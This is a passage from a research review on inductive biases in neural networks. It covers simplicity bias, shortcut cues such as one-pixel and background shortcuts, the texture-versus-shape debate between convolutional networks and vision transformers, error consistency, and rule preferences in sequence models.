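The first step of the argument has support. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reviews experiments in which randomly drawn networks were exponentially more likely to compute functions with short descriptions. The second step, from random draws to training, is less well supported. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) describes Guess & Check, a method that draws random weights until a network fits the training data. On very simple tasks, networks found this way generalised much like those trained by gradient descent.

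In other experiments, randomly drawn networks that fitted the training data perfectly did badly on new examples. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) suggests that the results conflict because the training sets differed in size. In binary networks, the advantage of gradient-based training over random drawing generally shrank as the training set grew. If this explanation is right, volume may explain more about training on large datasets than on small ones. However, these experiments measure accuracy on ordinary new examples, so they do not show which of two tied cues a randomly drawn network would use.

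The role of flatness is more doubtful. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is an optimiser designed to seek flat regions. If flatness draws networks to easy cues, SAM should make them neglect hard cues even more. Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, found the reverse. Using CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, they trained a probe to read gender, the hard cue, from a network's internal features. Hair colour was the easy cue. The probe was wrong 20.9 per cent of the time after ordinary training and 15.1 per cent after SAM. Springer and colleagues attribute this to SAM slowing the learning of features that the network has already learned well. But a probe only measures what a network has encoded, and the network may still base its answers on the easy cue.

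Under the parameter-space account, architecture can also affect which functions a network favours. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) examined untrained networks with random weights and found that their simplicity bias depends on their components. Residual connections, layer normalisation and the ReLU activation function (which replaces negative numbers with zero) favour simple functions, while multiplying internal signals together, as attention does, favours more complex ones. An untrained GPT-2, a transformer language model, still generated fairly simple sequences, which suggests that its other components offset the effect of attention.

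Teney and colleagues then altered a network's design to change which cue it tended to learn. They trained small fully connected networks on images of a handwritten digit next to a band of colour. Both the digit and the colour predicted the number that the network had to output. They multiplied the input to each activation function by a constant. With tanh, Gaussian or sine activations, a small constant biased the untrained network towards simple functions, and after training it relied on colour. An intermediate constant made the digit easier for the network to learn.

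So a design choice can determine which of two cues a network uses when the data stay the same. But this choice doesn't separate convolutional networks from transformers. ResNet20 and the vision transformer both have residual connections and ReLU-like activations, which could be why they ranked the DSprites cues alike.

### Easy cues and reliable cues

Outside the laboratory, two cues rarely predict the label equally well. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a cue's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). Scimeca and colleagues had equalised predictivity and let availability vary. Hermann and colleagues varied both and found that networks can rely on a more available cue even when another is more predictive.

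Their theory, for a very wide two-layer ReLU network, gives a simple condition. Let $a_i$ be the strength with which cue $i$ appears in the input, and let $\mu_i$ measure its reliability. The network is more sensitive to cue 1 than to cue 2 when

$$a_1\mu_1>a_2\mu_2.$$

A cue that is right 90 per cent of the time has $\mu\approx1.28$, and one that is right 85 per cent of the time has $\mu\approx1.04$. The less reliable cue should therefore have more influence once it is about 1.24 times as strong as the other. The theory relies on several approximations and predicts the direction of the bias better than its size. Purely linear networks don't have this bias, and deeper networks showed more of it in the experiments.

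Hermann and colleagues also tested ResNet-18, a convolutional network, on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both predicted the label. The network relied too heavily on the circle's colour when the circle was much larger, even if the square's colour was more reliable. They didn't test a transformer.

*Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* varies reliability in both architectures. Each picture has a correct class $Y$, given by its shape or object, and a texture $T$ that matches the class with probability $p$. With $K$ classes, the texture carries this much information about the correct answer, in bits:

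$$I(Y;T)=\log_2K+p\log_2p+(1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{K-1}.$$

For four classes and a texture that matches 75 per cent of the time, the three terms are 2, −0.311 and −0.896, which add up to about 0.79 bits. A perfectly reliable texture would give 2 bits, so this one gives only about 40 per cent of the information needed to identify the class. A texture that matches 25 per cent of the time gives no information.

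The researchers trained a small convolutional network and a small attention-based network from scratch on each of two tasks. In the first, the label was one of four shapes and the texture was a strong shortcut. In the second, the label was a handwritten digit, and the texture matched it perfectly throughout training. Conflict accuracy is the share of correct answers when texture and label disagree, and texture choice is the share of answers that follow the texture.

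| Task | Network | Conflict accuracy | Texture choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Convolutional | 0.056 | 0.879 |
| Shapes | Transformer | 0.038 | 0.937 |
| Digits | Convolutional | 0.032 | 0.901 |
| Digits | Attention-based | 0.480 | 0.401 |

In the shape task, both networks followed the texture almost completely. In the digit task, the convolutional network did so again, but the attention-based network followed the digit slightly more often than the texture. Part of this gap may be because the convolutional network was worse at reading digits. When the texture had matched the digit only a quarter of the time in early training, the attention-based network was right on 95.4 per cent of the conflict pictures and the convolutional network on 63.3 per cent, and most of the convolutional network's errors followed neither cue. When the texture had always matched the digit, however, most of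 its errors followed the texture.

The order of training mattered at least as much as the architecture. In the shape task, when the researchers first trained another copy of the convolutional network on pictures with random textures, its conflict accuracy rose from 0.056 to 0.812. Blurring or otherwise degrading the early pictures helped much less, because texture could still predict the label.

The researchers also trained simple classifiers, or probes, on the features of frozen networks, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. They used CIFAR-10 photographs (small images of ten kinds of object) with textures laid over them. As the match rose from 10 to 75 to 100 per cent, average conflict accuracy fell from 0.569 to 0.449 to 0.114. This shows how easily a biased classifier can exploit existing features, but not what the underlying networks would have learned from biased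 pictures, since their weights never changed.

The researchers also trained whole networks on the CIFAR-10 pictures, but only convolutional ones. Early training with a 10 per cent match gave a conflict accuracy of 0.305, compared with 0.088 for a 75 per cent match. After one further pass through data with a strong texture shortcut, the 0.305 fell to 0.047, and after 48 passes it was zero. They warn against ranking architectures by the study's results, which don't show whether a transformer would have lost its early advantage as quickly.

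### From a single pixel to a whole background

A shortcut can be as small as one pixel. In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) altered one pixel in every CIFAR-10 training picture, using the same colour and place for all pictures of a class. For each class, they searched 8,192 combinations of place and colour for the change that differed most, and most consistently, from the original pictures. Networks trained on the altered pictures reached nearly 100 per cent training accuracy. The table shows their accuracy on ordinary test pictures, where guessing would give 10 per cent.

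| Network | Trained on clean pictures | Trained on altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 (convolutional) | 70.27% | 22.19% |
| ResNet-18 (convolutional) | 94.01% | 15.56% |
| WideResNet-28-10 (convolutional) | 96.08% | 12.76% |
| DenseNet-121 (convolutional) | 94.10% | 11.45% |
| CVT-7-4 (compact transformer) | 87.46% | 18.21% |
| CCT-7-3×1 (compact transformer) | 88.98% | 17.95% |

Both transformers' results fall within the range of the convolutional networks' results. To check that the networks had learned the pixel, Wu and colleagues moved the altered pixels onto pictures of other classes. ResNet-18 then predicted the pixel's class 72.43 per cent of the time. Network size made no consistent difference across networks with 0.37 to 146 million parameters.

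Changing the training pictures made far more difference than changing the architecture. When Wu and colleagues combined two kinds of augmentation, one of which blanks out random squares, ResNet-18's accuracy recovered to 79.70 per cent. With adversarial training, which makes a network resist small changes spread over the whole picture, its accuracy was 11.08 per cent.

The loss surface was flatter after training on the altered pictures, as the parameter-space account predicts. Wu and colleagues prefer the explanation that gradient descent settles on a solution close to its starting point. When training accuracy first reached 90 per cent, the weights had moved much less than they did on clean pictures. But when they further trained a ResNet-18 that had already learned clean CIFAR-10 on the altered pictures, it still adopted the pixel. A network trained on clean pictures already classifies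 99.52 per cent of the altered ones correctly, so this one started very close to a good solution, and closeness alone can't easily explain why it switched to the pixel.

*Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (Suhail and Sethi, 2025) did find a difference between the architectures. Suhail and Sethi added a 4×4-pixel white patch to images from four datasets, placing it so that its location indicated the class. When they removed the patch, vision transformers lost the most accuracy, followed by fully connected networks and then convolutional networks. Higher learning rates increased reliance on the patch in all three.

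A vision transformer receives position as part of its input, so location is the cue on which one would most expect the architectures to differ. But access to position can't fully explain the transformer's reliance on the patch. A fully connected network relied on the patch less, even though its separate weights for every pixel give it at least as direct access to location.

Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, found the opposite ranking for transformers with large-scale pretraining, which were more robust to misleading correlations than popular convolutional networks. The main reason was that they generalised better from the training examples in which the correlation failed. This advantage would not help if the cues were perfectly correlated in training, because there would be no such examples.

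*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* provides a more closely matched comparison. It takes four networks pretrained on ImageNet and trains each further with AdamW, once on clean data and once on data with a shortcut. In CIFAR-10, the shortcut was a prominent digit in the corner that indicated the class. In Waterbirds, it was the background behind the bird, and in CelebA it was gender, which predicted hair colour. The shortcut appeared in nearly all the training examples. The table shows how many percentage points the shortcut added to each network's error on clean test pictures.

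| Network | Corner digit | Background | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti (vision transformer) | 14.1 | 17.9 | 14.6 |
| ResNet-18 (convolutional) | 21.0 | 16.1 | 13.5 |
| VGG-11 (convolutional) | 45.2 | 22.8 | 15.3 |
| ConvNeXt-T (modernised convolutional) | 9.7 | 10.1 | 15.0 |

The transformer is never the best or the worst of the four networks. On the corner digit, the convolutional networks differ from one another by more than 35 points, so knowing that a network is convolutional is little help in predicting how much it will rely on the shortcut. On gender, all four networks perform almost the same.

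### Where in the network a shortcut takes hold

The main purpose of *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* was to find out which layers are responsible. The researchers divided each network into six blocks and trained versions in which some blocks learned from clean data and others from data with the shortcut. Let $e(A,B)$ be the error on clean test pictures when the early blocks learned from data $A$ and the late blocks from data $B$, with $C$ for clean and $S$ for shortcut. Two differences then describe what the early blocks contribute:

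$$\text{encoding}=e(S,S)-e(C,S),\qquad \text{forgetting}=e(S,C)-e(C,C).$$

Encoding is the extra harm caused by early blocks having learned to represent the shortcut, when the late blocks are able to use it. Forgetting is the harm that remains even if the late blocks learn from clean data, because the early blocks have lost useful features. Moving the boundary between early and late blocks one block at a time showed where each kind of harm builds up.

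No single block accounted for all of either. The next table gives the share of encoding that had built up by the end of the third block.

| Network | Corner digit | Background | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti (vision transformer) | 81% | 51% | 16% |
| ResNet-18 | 39% | 37% | 7% |
| VGG-11 | 19% | 33% | 13% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 30% | 25% | 5% |

The transformer encoded the corner digit much earlier than the convolutional networks did. This would make sense if attention can pick out a small region of the image at once, while convolution needs several layers to do so. The comparison is rough, though, because the researchers split the transformer into equal parts but split the convolutional networks where their feature maps shrink. For gender, which depends on many features of a face, all four networks did most of their encoding in the fifth block. Across all the experiments with pretrained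 networks, the dataset by itself explained 45.7 per cent of the variation in where encoding happened, and the architecture explained 26.3 per cent.

Architecture explained only 9.1 per cent of the variation in where forgetting happened, while the optimiser explained 33.5 per cent. In all 12 combinations of network and dataset in the table, between 67 and 88 per cent of the forgetting came from the final layer, meaning that most of the extra error disappeared when that layer learned from clean data and the earlier layers still learned from data with the shortcut. The features needed for the intended task were largely still present in both the transformer and the convolutional networks. This resembles Shah and colleagues' condition for goal misgeneralisation, that a little tuning would be enough for the system to do what its designers wanted.

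## Texture and shape in image classifiers trained on photographs

In ordinary photographs, an object's shape and texture match the same label. A cat has both a cat's outline and a cat's fur, so a network trained on photographs can label cats correctly using either one. Since 2018, researchers have argued about whether convolutional networks use shape or texture, and whether vision transformers differ. They have tested both architectures on the same images, but mostly with pretrained networks that differed in training as well as architecture.

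### A cat with an elephant's skin

Convolutional networks could still classify pictures that had lost their overall structure, and they did badly on sketches, which have outlines but no texture. These findings didn't fit the assumption, once held by many researchers, that the networks recognise objects by shape, with early layers detecting edges and later layers combining them into parts and then whole objects.

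In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) put shape and texture in conflict. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface pattern of another, to combine 160 pictures of objects with 48 pictures of textures. One of the 1,280 resulting images has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. Four convolutional networks had correctly identified every object and texture separately. The networks and a group of people then sorted the combined images into 16 categories, such as cat, car and clock. The people saw each image for a fifth of a second, and their instructions favoured neither shape nor texture.

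The usual summary of such a test is the shape bias,

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}}+n_{\text{texture}}},$$

where $n_{\text{shape}}$ and $n_{\text{texture}}$ count the answers that match the shape and the texture. Answers that match neither drop out. People had a shape bias of 95.9 per cent. The networks scored 42.9 (AlexNet), 31.2 (GoogLeNet), 22.1 (ResNet-50) and 17.2 per cent (VGG-16). ResNet-50, a residual network with 50 layers, gave the elephant-skinned cat a 63.9 per cent probability of being an Indian elephant.

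### Convolution or the training pictures?

Convolution seemed to explain the reliance on texture, because each filter covers a small neighbourhood, and a patch of fur fits into a much smaller window than the outline of a cat. BagNets are versions of ResNet-50 that can only add up evidence from small windows. With windows nine pixels wide, a BagNet had the correct ImageNet label among its top five guesses 70.0 per cent of the time, compared with 92.9 per cent for the ordinary ResNet-50. A network can therefore do fairly well on ImageNet without recognising any whole shape.

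But that also depends on the photographs. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. When they trained and tested networks on these pictures, the nine-pixel BagNet reached only 10.0 per cent accuracy, while ResNet-50 reached 79.0 per cent and its shape bias rose from 22 to 81 per cent. Convolution doesn't stop a network from learning shape, though it might still bias the network towards texture when both cues predict the label.

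In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) tested whether convolutional networks learn texture more easily than shape. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to classify images whose shape and texture conflicted, using one or the other as the label. The fairest comparison used large letters made up of small copies of another letter, because "shape" and "texture" then differ only in size. Both networks learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed less data and training time to learn the large letter.

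Hermann and colleagues found that data augmentation had a larger effect. Standard training uses a random crop of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8 per cent of its area. Such a crop often cuts through the outline of an animal but leaves plenty of fur. Replacing random crops with central ones raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5 to 28.4 per cent. In another series of runs, they kept random crops and added other changes one after another, so each row of the table includes all the changes above it.

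| Training of ResNet-50 | Answers matching shape | Answers matching texture | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion | 15.3% | 44.2% | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 17.2% | 38.8% | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| Noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| More frequent distortion | 33.3% | 27.1% | 55.2% | 72.0% |
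| Three times as much training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

With the same architecture throughout, the network went from mostly following texture to mostly following shape, and its ordinary accuracy fell by 5.5 points. Differences between architectures had a small effect by comparison. Hermann and colleagues also tested models that replaced convolution with self-attention and found no substantial difference in texture bias.

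Early tests of vision transformers suggested a larger difference. Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues (2021), in *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?*, compared four vision transformers with one ResNet, all trained on the same two collections of photographs, and found a higher shape bias in the transformers. Further training with augmented pictures raised it in both kinds of network. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, tested 52 models, including five vision transformers. They also found a higher shape bias in the transformers than in most standard convolutional networks, but convolutional networks with strong adversarial training scored higher than nearly all the other models. The transformers' advantage was therefore well within the range that training could produce in a ResNet-50.

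### Three faults in the conflict images

All of these results depend on the conflict images or on images much like them. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) identifies three faults in the original experiment.

The first fault is that style transfer carried over colours and pieces of shape, such as the contours of parts, along with the texture. A network that answered "chair" may therefore have recognised part of a chair. The second is that the texture covered the whole image, including the background, while the shape appeared only once. A network that adds up evidence from all positions would receive much more evidence for the texture. The third is that people answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to match shapes when they were unsure.

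*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* also reports that the images were often hard to recognise. People asked to name both cues got the shape right 78 per cent of the time and the texture only 42 per cent. Convolutional networks, choosing among all 1,000 ImageNet labels, named the shape in 4 per cent of the images and the texture in 21 per cent. Shape bias counts only the answers that match the shape or the texture, so a network that names the shape 8 per cent of the time and the texture 2 per cent gets the same score as one with 80 and 20 per cent.

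This matters for the adversarially trained networks. To measure each cue separately, *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* uses images that contain only outlines or only patches of texture. If the correct label for image $i$ is in place $r_i$ on the network's ranked list of answers, its sensitivity to the cue is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}.$$

A correct first guess counts 1, a correct second guess counts ½, and so on. One adversarially trained ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 74 per cent on the old conflict images, compared with 22 per cent for an ordinary ResNet-50. But its sensitivity to shape was 0.43, lower than the ordinary network's 0.56, so its high shape bias did not come from a greater ability to recognise shapes.

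### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues proposed suppressing one cue and measuring how much accuracy a network keeps. They chose 50 photographs from each of 16 categories and altered each photograph in four ways. They cut the picture into a three-by-three grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt global shape. A six-by-six grid also disrupted local shape, such as the outline of an ear. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the picture to grey. Twenty people did the same task, this time choosing from a list of words instead of icons.

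The table shows accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

| | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| **Convolutional networks** | | | | |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
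| ConvNeXt | 93.8 | 60.6 | 91.0 | 96.1 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| **Transformers** | | | | |
| ViT | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| DeiT | 93.8 | 73.0 | 92.6 | 96.9 |
| Swin | 92.4 | 71.3 | 90.6 | 94.1 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The basic ResNet-50 lost a fifth of its accuracy on images without texture but nearly three-quarters on images without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks have no inherent texture bias and mainly use local shape.

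The two losses are hard to compare directly, however, because the alterations differed in strength. By the researchers' measurements, the smoothing filter left about 52 per cent of the texture, while shuffling a six-by-six grid left only about 18 per cent of the shape. A filter that removed more texture might have caused a larger loss. Comparisons between networks are more reliable, since every network was tested on the same altered pictures.

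Those comparisons again show a large effect of training. The basic ResNet-50 trained for 100 passes through the data, with only random crops and mirror images as augmentation. The modern recipe used 600 passes, a different optimiser and much heavier augmentation, including blending pictures and pasting parts of one into another. It raised the accuracy retained without local shape from 28 to 62 per cent, close to the plain vision transformer's 64 per cent. Modern training doesn't always have this effect. EfficientNet kept only 24 per cent, even though its training drew on 300 million extra pictures.

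The closest comparison between the two architectures is between DeiT, a transformer, and ConvNeXt, a convolutional network. Both were trained only on ImageNet, for 300 passes, with the same type of optimiser and nearly identical augmentation. DeiT kept 73 per cent of its accuracy without local shape and ConvNeXt kept 61 per cent, while their other scores were within two points of each other. Attention could explain the difference, but DeiT also has three times as many parameters. Unlike the others, CLIP was trained to match 400 million pictures with their captions, and it came closest to people.

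Shuffling also creates seams between the pieces. To measure their effect, Burgert and colleagues drew the seams of a shuffled eight-by-eight grid onto intact pictures. The basic ResNet-50 kept 54 per cent of its accuracy with the seams alone and 7 per cent with the pieces shuffled. ConvNeXtV2 kept 91 and 35 per cent. Seams therefore explain part of the basic ResNet-50's poor result, and networks trained on pasted-together pictures may simply have adapted to them.

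Two studies tested transformers on images with disrupted textures and got different results. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) used probes to test whether recent vision transformers distinguish an object from its background. Randomising the textures made no difference in several of the models, so shape was enough for those models to do this task. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) used small CIFAR-10 pictures in which an attack had destroyed the texture but left some of the edges. A vision transformer kept 8 to 11 percentage points less of its accuracy than a second convolutional network at all but the mildest levels of distortion, although the researchers had predicted that the transformer would cope better. That transformer was small and trained from scratch, so a preference for shape may depend on scale or pretraining as well as on attention.

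### Preference and reliance

A conflict test shows which cue a network follows when texture and shape indicate different classes, and a suppression test measures how much accuracy falls when one cue is removed. The two results can differ and both be correct. Suppose a network can recognise a cat from its fur alone or from its outline alone. Removing either cue would barely reduce its accuracy, which would suggest that it relies on neither. But the same network might still classify by texture every time when shown a cat with an elephant's skin.

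The CoinRun experiments tested conflict by moving the coin away from the end of the level, and suppression by making the coin invisible. In Shah and colleagues' replication, the agent ran to the end of the level when the coin had moved, and hiding the coin hardly changed its score. An agent that could use either cue might also have scored well with the coin hidden, but gone to the coin when it was visible. Conflict tests therefore bear more directly on goal misgeneralisation, because they leave the intended goal available. Suppression tests help explain a result, because they can show whether the network could use the intended cue at all.

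The suppression method has critics too. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* applied it to ResNet-50 networks trained to make more use of shape, and the method failed to detect the expected shift. The paper's own measure detected the shift for categories chosen for their distinctive shapes or textures, but for less distinctive categories the effect was not statistically significant.

On that measure, the ordinary ResNet-50 was about equally sensitive to shape (0.56) and texture (0.57). Two plain vision transformers scored 0.75 and 0.72 for shape, but their training had included blended pictures. Eight ResNet-50 networks that also trained on blended pictures scored between about 0.74 and 0.85 for shape, so this augmentation could account for the transformers' whole advantage over the ordinary ResNet-50.

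Architecture still made a difference within each family. Among convolutional networks, sensitivity to shape rose with the size of the part of the image that can influence a single output (rank correlation 0.94). A BagNet with nine-pixel windows scored 0.05 for shape and 0.72 for texture. Swin, a transformer that limits attention to small windows and shifts them from layer to layer, was more sensitive to shape than the plain vision transformers, as was CMT, a hybrid of convolution and attention. Something besides access to the whole image in the first layer evidently also helps a network recognise shapes.

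### Photographs, medical images and aerial pictures

The useful cues also depend on the subject. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on five datasets from each of three fields: everyday photographs, medical images, and pictures of the ground from above (remote sensing). Since the datasets have different numbers of categories, they corrected the scores for guessing:

$$\text{retained accuracy}=\frac{A_{\text{suppressed}}-A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{original}}-A_{\text{chance}}}.$$

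With four categories, for example, random guessing gives 25 per cent accuracy, so a fall from 85 to 55 per cent halves the network's accuracy above chance.

For everyday photographs, shuffling harmed performance most, while removing texture or colour from the images had little effect on networks pretrained on ImageNet. The networks relied more on local shape than on texture for 88 per cent of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Colour generally mattered more in medical images, as one would expect for stained tissue and skin lesions, although chest X-rays are greyscale. Texture mattered for tissue and blood cells but had little effect for retinas and skin. The networks for aerial pictures relied heavily on both texture and colour, presumably because a field or a housing estate looks like a repeating pattern from above.

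When the aerial networks started from ImageNet weights, they lost up to 20 per cent less accuracy when texture or colour was removed, and up to 7 per cent more when shape was removed. Biases learned from everyday photographs had apparently carried over.

On everyday photographs, every convolutional network and transformer that Burgert and colleagues tested lost the most accuracy when local shape was removed. They tested only ResNet-50 on medical and aerial images, so their experiments don't show whether a transformer would also rely on colour in medical images or texture in aerial ones.

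Which cue is important for recognising an animal can depend on the other categories. Dai, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Image Feature Biases Exhibited by Deep CNN Models*, trained convolutional networks to distinguish pigs either from cats, dogs and lions or from hippopotamuses, walruses and sea lions, using the same pictures of pigs in both tasks. Weakening the pigs' texture harmed performance more in the second task, where hair was a better cue because only the pigs had it.

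### Do the networks make the same mistakes?

If two architectures learn the same shortcut, they should fail on the same pictures. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure of this called error consistency. It starts with the share of images, $c_{\text{obs}}$, on which two classifiers are either both right or both wrong. Accurate classifiers will often agree by chance, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected from two independent classifiers with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$:

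$$c_{\text{exp}}=p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2),\qquad \kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

A $\kappa$ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means that the two always succeed and fail together.

Suppose two classifiers are each right 90 per cent of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 81 per cent of the images and both wrong on 1 per cent, so they would agree on 82 per cent. If they actually agree on 94 per cent, then $\kappa=(0.94-0.82)/(1-0.82)\approx0.67$. In a set of 100 images, each would make ten errors and they would share seven of them, compared with one expected by chance.

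Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann found that convolutional networks were very consistent with one another in which images they misclassified. The highest $\kappa$, their measure of this consistency beyond chance, was 0.793, between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which differ greatly in depth and in how their layers connect. On the texture-shape conflict images, the average $\kappa$ between two people was 0.331, while $\kappa$ between ResNet-50 and a person was only 0.068.

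Few published values measure agreement between a convolutional network and a transformer. Geirhos and colleagues (2021) studied 52 models and report that most systematically agree in their errors, even when their training methods differ substantially. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) found a much lower average correlation of 0.23 between different deep networks on another dataset, about the same as between two monkeys. The paper attributes the very high values in earlier work to biases in the final step that turns a network's features into an answer. For example, if two networks tend to call any strange picture a bird, both will be right about birds and wrong about most other things, even if they process the pictures differently.

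The difficulty of the images can also inflate the score. *Trivial or impossible* (2021) argues that many test images are trivial or impossible for every model, and that these hide differences between models. For example, if every network gets the same 85 of 100 images right and the same 5 wrong, two networks might each have an independent 50 per cent chance of being right on each of the remaining 10. On average, both networks would be 90 per cent accurate and they would agree on 95 images, giving a $\kappa$ of about 0.72, even though their results are independent on the only images where they can differ.

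More often, researchers have compared each architecture with people. *LAION-C* (2025), which introduces a test set of heavily distorted pictures, reports $\kappa$ between 0.15 and 0.45 for various models. Tuli and colleagues found that vision transformers were closer to people than a ResNet was when measured by $\kappa$, which ignores which wrong answer a classifier gives. When they compared the specific mistakes, the ResNet was closer to people. The ranking may also depend on how distorted the pictures are. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) reports that one architecture errs more like people on moderately difficult pictures and the other on very difficult ones, but its abstract and introduction disagree about which is which.

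## Sequence models choosing between two rules that fit the same examples

Photographs contain too many cues to list, so it is hard to say exactly what rule an image classifier has learned. With simple sentences and short strings of letters, researchers can write out the candidate rules in full and train every network from scratch. Two such studies compare convolutional networks with transformers on identical examples, and their findings match for convolutional networks but differ for transformers.

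### Which verb moves to the front

To turn "the newts do see my yak who does fly" into a question, an English speaker moves "do" to the front. Two rules produce this question. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary (a helping verb such as "do" or "don't"). The hierarchical rule, the correct one, moves the auxiliary of the main clause. The rules produce different questions when another clause's auxiliary comes before the main clause's, as in "your zebras that don't dance do chuckle". The hierarchical rule gives "do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?" and the linear rule gives "don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?"

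In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) trained networks on questions that fit both rules, then tested them on sentences like the one about zebras, where the first word of the answer shows which rule the network followed. The networks were also trained to copy statements, including interrupted ones, so the test sentences were not entirely new to them. All the networks were recurrent, meaning they read one word at a time and update an internal state. Each used one of three kinds of recurrent unit, with one of two kinds of attention or none. Location-based attention selects positions in the input without using their content, while content-based attention uses the content. The table shows how often the first word followed the hierarchical rule (the median of 100 runs). The simple unit without attention failed at the ordinary task.

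| Recurrent unit | No attention | Location-based | Content-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | – | 43% | 64% |
| GRU | 1% | 78% | 17% |
| LSTM | 2% | 5% | 1% |

Content-based attention made the simple unit more hierarchical than location-based attention did, but made the GRU less so. The GRU and the LSTM are usually interchangeable, yet with location-based attention they learned different rules. This is partly because a GRU keeps its internal values between −1 and 1, while an LSTM's can grow without limit, which helps it count words and so track their positions. When McCoy and colleagues limited the LSTM's values in the same way, its score rose from 5 to 43 per cent. Removing the limit from the GRU lowered its score from 78 to 54 per cent. Chance also mattered, as scores for individual runs of the simple unit with content-based attention ranged from 17 to 90 per cent.

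The GRU did not show a hierarchical bias in a second task, where the networks had to put sentences such as "my zebra by the yaks swam" into the present tense. The hierarchical rule makes the verb agree with its subject ("swims"), and the linear rule makes it agree with the nearest noun ("swim"). Every network that read the words in order almost always chose the linear rule. Only a network whose computations followed the grammatical tree of each sentence was hierarchical in both tasks, scoring 99 and 94 per cent, and it needed the correct trees to do so. When its training questions required the linear rule, it learned that rule perfectly, so the tree structure gave it a preference without limiting what it could learn.

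Sequence models, like image classifiers, learn rules rather than goals. As with agents, though, their training can be consistent with more than one solution. The effect of inductive bias is easier to isolate in sequence models than in agents, because a sequence model's answers during training do not change which examples it sees next.

### Measuring a preference by description length

*What they do when in doubt* (Kharitonov and Chaabouni, 2020) compared convolutional networks, LSTMs and transformers on a task with only four training examples. The string aaaaaaaaa maps to a, aaaabaaaa to b, bbbbbbbbb to b, and bbbbabbbb to a. Two rules fit these examples. The hierarchical rule is to output the middle letter, since each string can be seen as matching pairs nested around a single letter. The linear rule is to output the fifth letter. The rules can give different answers on strings of other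 lengths. In aabaa, for example, the middle letter is b and the fifth is a.

The simplest measure of a network's preference for a rule is the share of training runs in which it follows that rule on every new string. But a network that follows the rule on 95 per cent of new strings counts the same as one that never follows it. Kharitonov and Chaabouni therefore also measured description length, the size of the message needed to send a rule's answers to someone who has a copy of the network.

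Suppose Alice has the strings and the answers, and Bob has only the strings. They start with identical untrained networks and agree on the random seed, the order of the strings and the training procedure. Alice first sends the four training answers, and both of them train their networks on these. The networks are still identical afterwards. Alice then starts sending the answers that one of the rules gives for the new strings. The network assigns a probability to every possible answer, and an efficient code uses short messages for probable answers. An answer with probability $p$ costs $-\ln p$ nats, where a nat is about 1.44 bits. Bob decodes the message, both retrain with the new example included, and Alice sends the next one. In total, she sends

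$$L=c-\sum_{t=2}^{k}\ln p_{t-1}(y_t\mid x_t),$$

where $p_{t-1}$ is the network's prediction before it has learned from answer $y_t$, and $c$ is the cost of the training answers. Kharitonov and Chaabouni subtract $c$, because it is the same for every rule.

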